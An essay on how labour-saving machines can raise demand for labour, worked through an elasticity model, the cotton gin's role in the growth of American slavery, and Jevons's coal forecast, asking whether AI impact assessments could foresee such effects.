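# Can AI Impact Assessments Foresee Perverse Effects of Labour-Saving AI? Lessons from Historical Rebound Cases

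## How labour-saving machines can increase the demand for labour

A labour-saving machine lets people produce the same amount of a good or service with fewer hours of work. The total amount of work often falls, as those who build and buy such machines usually expect, but in some well-documented cases it rose, and part of the added work was forced, dangerous or of low status. The cotton gin, a machine of the 1790s, replaced the slow work of separating cotton fibre from seed by hand, and American slavery went on growing for decades afterwards. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons similarly argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. Companies now deploy artificial intelligence (AI) to save labour in offices, warehouses and armies, which makes it more important to know when labour-saving machines reduce bad work and when they create more of it.

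### Rebound, backfire and reversal

If a machine does in one hour what took a worker ten, its direct effect is to save nine hours on each unit. A second-order effect comes from people's response to the technology rather than from its direct use. For example, the price falls, customers buy more, and the producer hires people to make the extra output. Second-order effects can also occur without a price change, as when people who get a safer tool take it into more dangerous places.

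Writers on AI use the term "second-order" more loosely. *Reality Check* (2025), a position paper on how to evaluate AI, applies it to any long-term outcome of using AI in the real world, including changes in behaviour and the workforce. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats mass unemployment as a possible first-order effect and the resulting political instability as second-order. It also notes that the literature on AI risk often neglects second-order effects.

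Energy economists have the most exact vocabulary for responses of this sort. Rebound is the share of an expected saving that disappears because people use more of what has become cheaper:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a factory installs a better engine and expects to save 100 tonnes of coal a year. If it saves 70 tonnes, the rebound is 30%. If it burns 20 tonnes more than before, the rebound is 120%. A rebound above 100% is called a backfire, meaning that total use rises. Santetti (2025) points out in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* that at exactly 100%, the whole saving has gone back into the economy as new energy use.

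When a good becomes cheaper, demand can rise for that good and for others. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), an evidence review for the UK Energy Research Centre, gives the example of a driver who buys a fuel-efficient car. Driving further is direct rebound, and spending the petrol savings on a flight is indirect rebound. Together they make up the economy-wide effect. Labour-saving machines can have both effects. When they make shirts cheaper, people may buy more shirts or spend the savings on something that other workers make.

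A machine's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Population and incomes grow for many reasons, so a rise in coal use or field labour after an invention does not prove that the invention caused it. This is a persistent problem with historical cases, because nobody can observe the alternative.

A reversal occurs when a technology increases the harm or work that people expected it to reduce. A reversal can happen without a backfire, because backfire concerns a whole quantity, such as tonnes of coal or hours of labour, while the harm in a reversal may be confined to one part of that quantity.

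### A worked example with two steps

Whether a labour-saving machine increases the demand for labour depends first on how much buyers respond to a lower price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. Economists call demand elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates the difference with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new technology lets each make ten. If buyers want about as many calculators as before, the firm dismisses nine workers. If they want far more at the lower price, it hires more workers.

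In that example, the whole job speeds up. But many goods take several steps to make, and a machine often takes over only one. The remaining manual step is the part that still needs human labour after another part has been automated.

Suppose a good needs 10 hours of work in step A and 5 in step B, for a total of 15. A machine cuts step A to 0.2 hours, so each unit now needs 5.2 hours. This example assumes that the price is proportional to labour hours, that wages stay the same and that employers can find as many workers as they want. The price then falls to 5.2/15, or about 35% of its old level. If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, output grows by a factor of (15 ÷ 5.2) raised to the power of the elasticity. The table gives the hours of labour divided by the number of units sold before the machine arrived.

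| Elasticity | Output (before = 1) | Hours in step A (before: 10) | Hours in step B (before: 5) | Total hours (before: 15) | Rebound in total labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 37% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 207% |

Total labour rises only if the price elasticity of demand exceeds 1. But labour in step B, which is still manual, rises at any elasticity above zero, because the machine makes the good cheaper, people buy more of it, and each extra unit still takes five hours of step B.

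*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) derives the rule for total labour. Let *A* be output per hour, *w* the wage and *D(p)* the quantity that buyers want at price *p*. In a competitive market the price equals labour cost, so *p = w/A*. The labour needed is *L = D(p)/A*. A 1% rise in productivity therefore raises the quantity sold by ε%, where ε is the elasticity of demand, and lowers the labour in each unit by 1%, so employment changes by (ε − 1)%. In step B, the labour in each unit stays at five hours, so employment changes by ε%.

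In the row for an elasticity of 0.5, the machine cuts total hours by two fifths but increases the hours spent on step B by 70%. If step A is tedious indoor work and step B is field labour under an overseer, the machine has saved labour overall while increasing the amount of the worse work. A forecast of total hours would miss this increase.

Step B also grows more when the machine removes a larger share of the total cost. Had step A taken 1 hour and step B 14, the same 98% cut in step A would have lowered the price by only about 7%. At an elasticity of 1.5, output and labour in step B would have risen by about 11%, compared with 390% in the main example. The danger arises when a machine removes an expensive bottleneck and the next step is disagreeable work that no machine can yet do.

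### What can break the result

The example holds the elasticity constant while the price falls by two thirds, and real demand seldom behaves that way. Bessen's explanation goes back to the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit. People put a good to many uses and value some of them more than others. While the good is expensive, most possible uses are not worth the price, and each price cut brings in many new ones. Once the good is cheap, buyers have already covered most of their uses and a further cut adds little. Bessen's rough estimates for American industries show how far this can go:

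| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment in each of these industries rose for decades while productivity grew quickly, then fell while productivity kept growing. Primary steel employed more than 500,000 production workers in 1958 and about 100,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for some of that loss. Fortune (2026) raises the same doubt about office work, where much of the demand for legal memos and financial models may already be satisfied. It points out that cash machines did not increase bank teller employment in the long run, and that accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew.

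Prices may also not fall. Bessen's derivation assumes that competition forces producers to pass the saving on to buyers. A monopolist who keeps the old price sells the old quantity and takes the saving as profit. In the two-step example, labour then drops to 5.2 hours and step B stays at 5 hours, however elastic demand is.

At an elasticity of 1.5, the producer needs almost five times as much labour in step B as before, and may not find enough workers at the old wage. Autor, in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, lists adjustments in labour supply among the factors that shape the outcome of automation. If employers have to raise wages to attract people, the price falls less and output grows less, so the demand for labour also rises less. But scarcity leads to higher wages only where workers are free to refuse, and some employers have had the power to force people to work instead.

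Finally, somebody may automate step B. Demand for the good then no longer creates demand for people, however elastic it is. Historically, automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 United States census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. But the incentive to automate grows as fewer manual tasks remain. Imas points out that a firm gains much more from automating the last manual task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because only automating the last one removes the wage bill.

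AI could also weaken the rule by filling the new jobs that growth creates. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the two-step example gives a large rise in human work, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. It rises by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8. An elasticity above 1 therefore protects or increases human employment only to the extent that the extra output still requires people to produce it. This is the first condition to check when assessing whether AI could increase the demand for labour as earlier machines did.

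### When more work is a harm

More work is not in itself a bad result, and software is a current example. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, faster than before, but total software output grew by about 9.3% a year. Measured in labour, this looks like backfire, but few people would call it a harm, since developers choose the work and can leave it.

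Whether extra work is harmful depends on the nature and conditions of the work. Employers may compel people to do it by force or threat, as under slavery. It may injure or kill workers. It may be poorly paid and low in status, or it may serve a war that the machine has helped to enlarge. Counting jobs or hours doesn't capture these differences, so a plantation and a software firm with equal growth in hours would get the same result.

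Automation can also lower the status of work through a separate mechanism, which depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that automation raised wages and reduced employment in occupations where it removed the less expert tasks, and did the opposite where it removed the expert tasks. Thompson's example, in an article by MIT Sloan, is taxi driving. Knowledge of local streets once set good drivers apart, but satellite navigation made it unnecessary, and the trade came to have many more drivers and lower pay. This result is also mixed, because people excluded by the old requirement could now get the job.

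Automation can also improve the work that remains. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the result is worthless unless every task goes well. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, workers can spend more time on the rest, and their income can rise because the remaining tasks now matter more. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can give more care to strategy. The model fits work that improves with attention, done by people who can bargain over the gain. It gives less reason for optimism about work that needs only manual labour and time, done by people who cannot leave.

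### Direction, size and timing

An impact assessment is a structured attempt, before or during a system's deployment, to list and weigh the system's effects on people and society. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes AI impact assessment as a systematic process of identifying benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks, over the short and long term.

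Whether such an exercise could catch a reversal depends on how detailed a prediction is required. A harm is foreseeable in direction if people could have known that it would rise, in size if they could have known by roughly how much, and in timing if they could have known when. A harm can be foreseeable in direction but not in size or timing. All three concern what people could have worked out from the information available at the time, which may be more than anyone actually predicted.

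Predicting the direction of a change requires the least information. To foresee that step B would grow in the two-step example, an observer needs to know that a person still has to do it, that workers are available, that the price will fall and that buyers will take more at a lower price, but does not need a figure for the elasticity. To foresee whether total labour would rise, the observer must also know whether the elasticity is above or below 1, which is much harder.

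Predicting the size of the effect requires the elasticity of demand itself, over a range of prices that buyers may never have seen. Even modern estimates vary widely. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) reports estimates for rented cloud computing of 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013, averages between 0.63 and 0.94 across groups of machines in a more recent study, and about 0.5 in another. In the two-step example, an elasticity of 0.5 would reduce total labour by two fifths, while 1.2 would increase it by almost a quarter. New uses make prediction harder still, because a demand curve drawn from existing customers leaves them out. Bessen remarks that past predictions of technological unemployment "reliably failed to anticipate major new applications of technology".

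The timing of job growth depends on when the machine spreads, its price falls, demand is satisfied and somebody automates the remaining step. In American textiles, jobs grew for more than a century before demand was satisfied. Bessen limited the 2019 analysis of AI to the next ten or twenty years because, after that, markets might become saturated or AI might replace whole occupations, and either would reverse the forecast.

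## The cotton gin and the growth of American slavery

Raw cotton consists of soft fibres, called lint, that cling to seeds. Ginning removes the seeds so that the lint can be spun, and a gin is any device that does this. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a new kind of gin on a plantation in Georgia. Over the next seventy years American cotton growing expanded enormously, and enslaved people did most of the work. The gin has since become a standard example of a labour-saving machine that led to more forced labour. Historians agree about the expansion but not about how much of it Whitney's machine caused.

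### Ginning before and after Whitney

Growers in North America planted two kinds of cotton. Sea Island cotton had long fibres that came away easily from its smooth seeds, but it grew only along the south-eastern coast. Upland cotton grew across much of the South, but its short fibres clung to its fuzzy seeds. According to Wilson's *The Inventor* (1954), cleaning one pound of Upland lint by hand took ten hours.

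For centuries, people in India and China had separated cotton fibre from its seeds with roller gins, which squeeze cotton through a gap wide enough for the fibre but too narrow for the seeds. Growers in the Americas drove them with treadles, animals and water. The historian Ariel Ron explains in Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* (2025) that this saved little labour because each pair of rollers still needed its own worker to feed it. In 1788 the inventor Joseph Eve designed a roller gin that fed itself, but it was complicated and unreliable.

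Whitney replaced the rollers with rows of wire teeth on a turning cylinder. The teeth pulled the cotton through narrow slits in a metal plate, which sheared off the seeds, and a rotating brush then swept the lint off the teeth. The machine was much faster than a roller gin, but it tore the fibres, and textile makers complained. Other gin makers soon replaced the wire teeth with circular saws, so this type of gin later became known as the saw gin.

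None of this changed the work in the fields, where people still planted, hoed and picked the cotton by hand. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, note that every early attempt to build a mechanical harvester failed and that cultivation remained hand labour as long as slavery lasted. In the two-step example of the previous section, ginning is step A and field work is step B.

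The gin's effect on field work depends on what it replaced. In 1811 a typical picker gathered about 40 pounds of cotton a day, seeds included. That yielded roughly ten pounds of lint, which one person would have needed ten days to clean by hand. Any decent gin therefore removed a huge part of the cost of cotton compared with hand cleaning, but Whitney's machine removed much less compared with a roller gin. Whitney made the second comparison in a letter home on 11 September 1793. He reported that one man turning the new gin could clean ten times as much cotton as by any earlier method, and that a man with a horse could do more than fifty men "with the old machines". Ron considers the figure of fifty an exaggeration but thinks that even a tenth of it would have been significant.

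### Cotton, land and enslaved people, 1790 to 1860

The population figures below come from the United States census. The other figures come from Olmstead and Rhode's 2008 study and their 2010 paper, *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US cotton output | 1800–1860 | Up sixty-fold |
| Cotton output per worker | 1800–1860 | Up fourfold |
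| Enslaved population | 1790–1860 | From about 700,000 to almost 4 million |
| Real price of cotton | 1800–1860 | Down 0.5% a year |
| Real price of enslaved men of prime working age | 1804–1860 | Up 1.9% a year |

The population figures, which people quote most often, are weak evidence of the gin's effect. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, and later growth came almost entirely from births. The number of enslaved people would probably have risen whatever crop they grew.

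Prices are better evidence of demand. Between 1804 and 1860 the enslaved population almost quadrupled, yet the real price of an enslaved man of prime working age almost tripled. A larger supply would normally lower the price, so slaveholders' demand for labour must have grown faster than the supply.

Cotton also took a growing share of that labour. If output rose sixty-fold and output per worker fourfold, then about fifteen times as many people worked in cotton in 1860 as in 1800. Births alone could not account for that increase. Owners moved enslaved people out of tobacco and other crops and sent them west.

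Olmstead and Rhode compare the Old South (mainly Georgia, the Carolinas and Virginia) with the New South (including Alabama, Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas). By 1840 a cotton worker in the New South produced twice as much as one in the Old South. The movement of labour between regions explains about half of the overall rise in output per worker. Enslaved people were forced to move west, some with their owners and others through a domestic slave trade that separated families. The cotton boom therefore harmed them through where and how they had to live, as well as through the hours they worked.

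### How much of the boom came from the gin

In the traditional textbook account, slavery was dying when Whitney arrived. In Wilson's version, which is typical, tobacco wore out the soil, the other crops made nobody rich, and some planters thought that an enslaved worker no longer earned the cost of upkeep. Some owners freed people or planned to in their wills. Then the gin made Upland cotton a cash crop. By 1803 the price of slaves had doubled, and planters no longer considered freeing anyone.

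This story began as one side's argument in a patent dispute, though that doesn't make it false. Whitney and a business partner, Phineas Miller, spent years suing the makers of rival gins. To win sympathy, Miller argued in public and in court that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without Whitney's invention. The judge largely accepted this argument and repeated it in the ruling, as Ron recounts in Commonplace.

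The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that demand for cotton mattered more than Whitney's gin, in a passage from *Slavery and American Economic Development* (2006) quoted on the blog elektratig. New spinning machinery sharply increased British demand for raw cotton from about 1785. In 1792 the mills lost their largest supplier, the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Cotton prices and the profits of planters on the American mainland rose steeply. By 1791 these planters were already using roller gins on every type of cotton they grew, and improved roller gins competed with Whitney's design for another thirty years. Wright calls the story of Whitney's decisive role "a storybook formula hardy enough to have survived fresh debunking in every generation". The order of events supports Wright, since *Slavery and the new history of capitalism* dates the start of British industrialisation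 to long before cotton from the American South began to arrive in the 1790s.

Prices help to separate the two explanations. If cheaper ginning had been the main cause of the boom, cotton should have become cheaper as output grew. When price and output rise together, the cause is usually rising demand, as Wright describes for the early 1790s. After 1800 the real price drifted down, which suggests that costs were falling too. But by then growers also had better seed, richer land and improving transport, so the gin explains only part of the fall in costs.

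AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, compared Whitney's gin with earlier progress in *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*. The group collected historical claims about how many pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and estimates that the gin was equivalent to 10 to 25 years of progress at the previous rate. It also found that cotton output had been growing quickly before 1793 and followed much the same path afterwards.

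Both findings rest on limited data. Most of the productivity claims are second-hand or third-hand, and the output series begins only in 1790, although export figures go back further. An unbroken trend is also weak evidence that the gin was unimportant. Output was tiny in 1790, and it may have kept growing at the same pace only because somebody removed an obstacle.

AI Impacts draws heavily on the leading history of the machine, Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003). Lakwete stresses continuity, arguing that growers had been planting more cotton for decades and that roller gins had given textile makers enough clean, long fibre. Yet she also writes that Whitney's gin "filled a vacuum". Large planters could afford Eve's machine, but most growers still depended on the foot gin, which took skill and a great deal of labour, and for them Whitney's gin was a real improvement.

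Accounts conflict on how quickly the gin spread. Ron notes that the United States had become Britain's largest cotton supplier by 1802, and thinks this was too early for Whitney's gin to have made much difference. According to AI Impacts, however, most plantations had one within five years. If so, the gin could well have contributed to growth before 1802. The question may stay open for some time. A recent conference poster, *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, criticises the new scholarship on slavery and capitalism for ignoring the machine itself.

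Most plausibly, British demand started the boom and the saw gin made it cheaper for inland growers to join. The two causes were connected, because high cotton prices gave inventors a reason to work on ginning. Whitney took up the problem after hearing planters talk about it.

### Why pickers brought in more cotton

Better gins could sustain sixty years of growth in cotton output only if more cotton came in from the fields. Planters had no use for more cotton than their enslaved workers could pick, so picking speed limited how much they planted. Olmstead and Rhode assembled the records of 142 plantations, with about 700,000 daily entries for 6,200 enslaved people. In these records, the average amount one person picked in a day increased about fourfold between 1801 and 1862.

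Picking rates rose more in the New South than in the Old. In 1811 pickers in both regions gathered about 40 pounds a day. By 1861 they averaged 83 pounds in the Old South and 126 in the New. Because the surviving records come disproportionately from the New South, Olmstead and Rhode also calculated an index that weights each region by its output. It grows by 2.0% a year instead of 2.3%, which is still more than a threefold increase.

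Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of it to new varieties of cotton. In 1806 Walter Burling, a Mississippi planter, brought seeds home from Mexico City. His neighbours crossed the Mexican plants with local ones and selected the best over many generations. The resulting varieties had larger bolls (the pods that hold the cotton) and were much easier to pick. Petit Gulf became one of the most popular.

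The historian Edward Baptist accepts the figures but, in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), calls torture the ultimate cause, while allowing that seeds played a part. Survivors of slavery said that each picker had a daily minimum weight. Pickers who fell short were whipped, and those who exceeded the minimum had it raised. On this view, people learned to pick faster because they had no other way to avoid the whip.

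Olmstead (2015), in *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told*, replied that owners who grew Sea Island cotton, rice and tobacco also had whips, but output per enslaved worker in those crops hardly rose. Slavery was already vicious in 1800, and Olmstead finds it hard to believe that owners then were gentle enough to settle for a quarter of what later owners extracted. In the daily records, one person's picking could vary by 30% or more from one day to the next, and it fell towards the end of each season, which does not fit a quota that only ever went up.

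Baptist answered that Sea Island cotton is a poor comparison. On the coast, owners of rice and Sea Island plantations set each person a fixed task and let them stop when they finished. Long-established communities resisted any increase in the task. Upland pickers had to work under watch until dark. The two kinds of plantation therefore differed in labour system as well as seed, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

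This is a fair objection, and the Sea Island sample is also small, with 34 observations against 468 for Upland cotton. But the objection doesn't account for tobacco. The timing also supports the seed explanation. Picking rates in the New South rose fastest in the 1820s and 1830s, when the new varieties were spreading there, and then slowed. For Baptist's explanation to hold, owners must have kept finding more effective ways to coerce people for sixty years, and commenters on Baptist's article objected that it identifies no such innovations. Whips and picking records were both already in use at the start of the century.

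The seed explanation is therefore better supported, but violence still mattered. When cotton became easier to pick, a free worker could have stopped earlier, but an enslaved worker was forced to keep picking until sundown, so the whole gain went to the owner.

The new seeds were in effect a second labour-saving technology, this time for picking, which the gin had not made faster. They cut the time needed to pick a pound of cotton by about three quarters, yet the number of people working in cotton still rose. Planters planted more cotton per worker and paid higher prices for enslaved workers. Faster picking did not protect the people who did it, because demand kept growing and they could not leave.

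### The South without Whitney

*The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch, 2018), which reviews sixty years of quantitative research, explains why low profits would not have ended slavery. If the work of enslaved people had earned less, their price would have fallen until it was profitable to own them again, so slavery could always compete with free labour. The textbook conclusion that slavery would have faded away without the gin therefore does not follow from its premises. A South without cotton might have been poorer and less determined to defend slavery, but ending it would still have required a political decision.

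If Wright is right about demand, Whitney's absence would have changed much less. British mills would still have wanted cotton, planters would still have owned people to put to work on it, and other inventors were already improving gins. AI Impacts roughly estimates that, at the old rate of progress, ginning would have taken 10 to 25 years to reach the same productivity. High cotton prices would probably have shortened that delay, but it could still have mattered to hundreds of thousands of people.

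The dispute over picking rates makes Whitney even less important. Whether pickers became faster because of better seed or violence against enslaved workers, much of the later rise in output per worker came from changes in the fields and the move west. Any other gin that could clean Upland cotton cheaply would have served as well.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, Wright also considers the opposite case, in which the gin exists but the new Constitution abolished slavery in 1790. Family farmers might then have settled the cotton region as they settled Ohio and Illinois. Unlike sugar, cotton needed no large investment and grew efficiently on farms of any size. Wright (2020), in *Slavery and Anglo-American Capitalism Revisited*, argues that the early growers used enslaved labour simply because they already owned it and were looking to replace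 their declining crops.

Events after the Civil War support this argument. White farmers in the Piedmont, the hilly country inland from the coast, became the largest source of additional cotton, and by the 1880s the price in Liverpool had returned to its pre-war level. Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, even doubts that the South grew more cotton under slavery than free farmers would have. Cheaper ginning and rising demand increased the need for field workers, but it was the law of slavery that let owners meet this need by force.

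### What people foresaw

On 22 August 1787, six years before the gin, Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut told the convention drafting the US Constitution that population growth would make poor labourers so plentiful that slaves would become useless. "Slavery in time will not be a speck in our Country," he predicted. He had some evidence for this, since Massachusetts had already abolished slavery and Connecticut had made provision to do so. The forecast also supported his argument that the convention should not "intermeddle" with the slave trade. The Constitution then prevented Congress from banning slave imports before 1808.

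Others in the same debate expected slavery to last. According to James Madison's notes, Charles Cotesworth Pinckney said that South Carolina and Georgia could not do without slaves, and George Mason of Virginia warned that settlers in the West were already calling for slaves and would fill the country with them if they could get them. Mason correctly predicted the westward spread without knowing about the gin. Ellsworth had assumed that northern conditions applied to the whole country. The population did grow as he expected, but cotton increased the demand for labour, and free families could take up their own land instead of working for planters.

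Whitney's letter of September 1793 shows what he expected of the gin. Several gentlemen at the plantation had agreed, he wrote, that a machine to clean cotton quickly would be "a great thing both to the Country and to the inventor". He hoped for a good profit and asked the family to keep the matter secret. He also wrote that the machine made the labour fifty times less "without throwing any class of People out of business".

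Those two claims can both be true only if people gin far more cotton or find other work, and Whitney did not say which he expected. Output grew so much that the total labour of ginning may not have fallen. US Treasury figures put cotton exports at under half a million pounds in 1793 and 93 million pounds in 1810. Even if each pound took only a fiftieth of the former labour, ginning the exports of 1810 would have taken almost four times as many hours as ginning those of 1793. This calculation is rough because it leaves out cotton that Americans used at home and takes Whitney's figure at face value. Still, it suggests that Whitney was right about employment, though he missed the most important consequence, the growth of slavery.

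In the printed letter, which marks one cut, Whitney gives money and usefulness to the country as his motives and does not mention slavery. This contradicts a popular version of the story, found in *“Cotton Gin” AI Risk*, an online post that uses the gin as a warning about AI, which says that "Eli Whitney tried to reduce enslaved labor by creating a replacement machine". The only support in the post's footnotes is a link to an online encyclopaedia. The post is right that cheaper processing led to more cotton growing, but the gin was not a failed attempt to help enslaved people. Whitney does not seem to have considered them, at least in writing to family.

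Planters saw at once that the gin would lead to more cotton. In Wilson's account, the men who watched the first demonstration immediately ordered whole fields planted with Upland cotton, and within weeks the district had planted more than Whitney could have ginned in a year. Wilson was writing popular history and gives no source for the scene, but the behaviour makes sense because anyone who owned land and workers could profit from planting early.

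Neither Whitney's letter nor the speeches of 1787 connect a gin with the growth of slavery, but a planter, a merchant or an opponent of slavery may have made the connection in the 1790s and written it down elsewhere. In any case, whether the outcome was foreseeable depends on what people could have worked out, and by this standard the three grades differ.

The direction of the effect was foreseeable in 1793. An observer in Georgia knew that people would still have to plant, hoe and pick the cotton, that British mills wanted more of it, and that cheaper ginning would make it more profitable to grow. The observer also knew that enslaved people did the field work on plantations and that their owners were looking for a better crop. Anyone who knew this could conclude, without economic theory, that more enslaved people would end up in cotton fields. Predicting that slavery would survive was harder,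 because its survival depended on politics as well as on cotton, but Pinckney and Mason had given reasons to expect it.

Nobody could have foreseen the sixty-fold increase in output, because it depended on decades of further growth in British industry, on seeds that did not arrive from Mexico until 1806, and on land that the United States did not yet own. Even Whitney and Miller, who had the most to gain, underestimated it. Whitney did not expect to make "an independent fortune". The two men at first planned to install the gins themselves and keep one pound of cotton in every three. Wilson remarks that they had no idea how far planting would spread, or that such terms would have brought them millions of dollars a year. Planters refused to pay and copied the machine instead, so the patent did little to keep the price of ginning high.

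Someone in 1793 could easily have predicted when the gin would start to raise demand for forced labour, but not how long that demand would last. Cotton is an annual crop, so planters could respond within a single season, and by Wilson's account they did. The duration depended on when Britain would have enough cotton, when a machine could pick it, and whether the United States would abolish slavery first. Nobody had grounds to expect that abolition would take another seventy-two years and a civil war, or that planters would still rely on hand picking when it came.

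## Coal, Jevons's forecast and measured rebound

For coal, unlike cotton, someone argued in advance that a saving would lead to more use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons warned that Britain owed its industrial lead to cheap coal and could not rely on it for ever. He argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain use up its coal faster. Many people expected them to stretch the supply, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas".

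### Jevons's argument

Jevons supported the claim by comparing coal with labour. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work for a time, but also makes products cheaper, and that the resulting demand eventually creates more employment than before. He believed the sewing machine had raised the wages of many seamstresses and harmed hardly any. He expected the same principle to apply even more strongly to coal, because so many industries used it.

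An industry's coal use equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. Jevons argued that when blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and buyers take more of it. Eventually, the larger number of furnaces more than makes up for the coal saved in each one. If this did not happen within the iron trade, he argued, cheaper iron would stimulate other industries, which would burn more coal.

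Jevons did not calculate how strongly buyers of iron had to respond to a lower price for total coal use to rise. The response must be large, because coal is only part of the cost of iron. Let *s* be coal's share of that cost and ε the elasticity of demand for iron. If furnaces need 1% less coal per ton, the price falls by *s*% and the quantity sold rises by ε*s*%. Total coal use then changes by (ε*s* − 1)%, so it rises only if ε is greater than 1/*s*. If coal makes up a third of the cost, the elasticity must exceed 3. Bessen's estimate of 3.49 for American steel in 1860 would just meet this condition, but the late twentieth-century estimate of 0.16 would fall far short. The argument about other industries is harder to test, since a rise in coal use anywhere in the economy would seem to confirm it.

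The best evidence came from the steam engine. Thomas Savery's engine of 1698 wasted so much heat that it was too expensive for general use. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engines did far more work with the same amount of coal. An average engine of 1769 raised 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. An average Cornish pumping engine of 1830 raised 43 million, though from a slightly heavier bushel. British coal use grew about eightfold in the sixty years before Jevons wrote.

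The Savery example is sound. When a machine is too wasteful for anyone to run, an improvement that makes it affordable can only increase the coal it burns. The example is less relevant to later improvements, when most possible users already have an engine. The growth in national coal use is even weaker evidence, because Britain's population, railways and exports were also growing.

Jevons reported that Scottish iron smelters had cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third of the old amount, yet their total coal use grew tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron output must therefore have grown at least thirtyfold. But the new method, which blew heated air into the furnace, also made a cheap local ore usable, so the fuel saving was not the only reason for the growth.

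British iron and steel makers later burned less coal, with their use falling from 32 million tons in 1869 to 28 million in 1903, according to the 1906 edition of Jevons's book, revised by the economist A. W. Flux. Critics had been saying since the 1870s that experience contradicted Jevons on this point. Flux replied that the growth had moved abroad. World output of pig iron had roughly quadrupled over the same period, and the coal used worldwide to make iron and steel had probably doubled. The apparent effect of fuel-saving furnaces on coal use therefore depends on whether one counts coal burned in Britain or worldwide.

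### The forecast and what happened

Jevons projected British coal use for the century after 1861 by applying the recent growth rate, about 3.5% a year, to the 84 million tons raised that year. The table compares his projection with the coal Britain actually raised. The projections for 1903 and 1913 apply the same rate to years between Jevons's ten-year steps.

| Year | At 3.5% growth a year (million tons) | Coal actually raised (million tons) |
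|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 355 | 230 |
| 1913 | 500 | 287 |
| 1961 | 2,608 | Below 287 |

Our World in Data puts actual output in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, the all-time peak. Output in 1961 was therefore less than a ninth of the projection.

Jevons drew up the table to show that such growth could not last. Over 110 years it would have required about 100 billion tons of coal, while the geological estimate he used put all British coal within 4,000 feet of the surface at 83 billion. Many readers nevertheless took the table as a failed prediction. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2001) recounts that Flux complained of two Royal Commissions doing so, and that Keynes called Jevons's argument "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936.

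Jevons's own forecast was more modest than his hypothetical table. He wrote that even if growth slowed within half a century, consumption would probably be three or four times as high by then. Britain mined about 93 million tons of coal in 1864 and 287 million in 1913, just over three times as much. The usual verdict, that Jevons was right about the mechanism and wrong about the size, therefore fits the table but not the fifty-year forecast.

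Jevons made a larger mistake about how the growth would end. He expected deeper mines to make coal expensive and so hold back British industry within a century. The introduction to the first edition of *The coal question* rules out any more powerful substitute. Instead, oil, gas and other sources of energy replaced coal while much of it was still in the ground. Coal output fell quickly after 1960, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026) puts it at only 120,000 tonnes for 2025.

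It is also uncertain how much of the growth before 1913 came from efficiency, but Flux noted that coal output grew much faster while the steam engine was spreading than afterwards. This suggests that efficiency mattered most when it opened up new uses for steam.

The growth in coal also created more dangerous work. Steam engines drained the mines, but people still had to go underground to cut the coal. Official figures in the 1906 edition show 267,000 men and boys in coal mining in 1861 and 646,000 in 1901. Output per miner hardly changed, at roughly 310 tons a year around 1861 and 330 around 1901, so nearly all the extra coal required extra miners.

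### Rebound in homes, cars and whole economies

Most modern measurements of rebound concern households, but Jevons set household coal use aside to concentrate on industry. Modern studies usually compare how much people drive or heat their homes when the energy cost of doing so differs.

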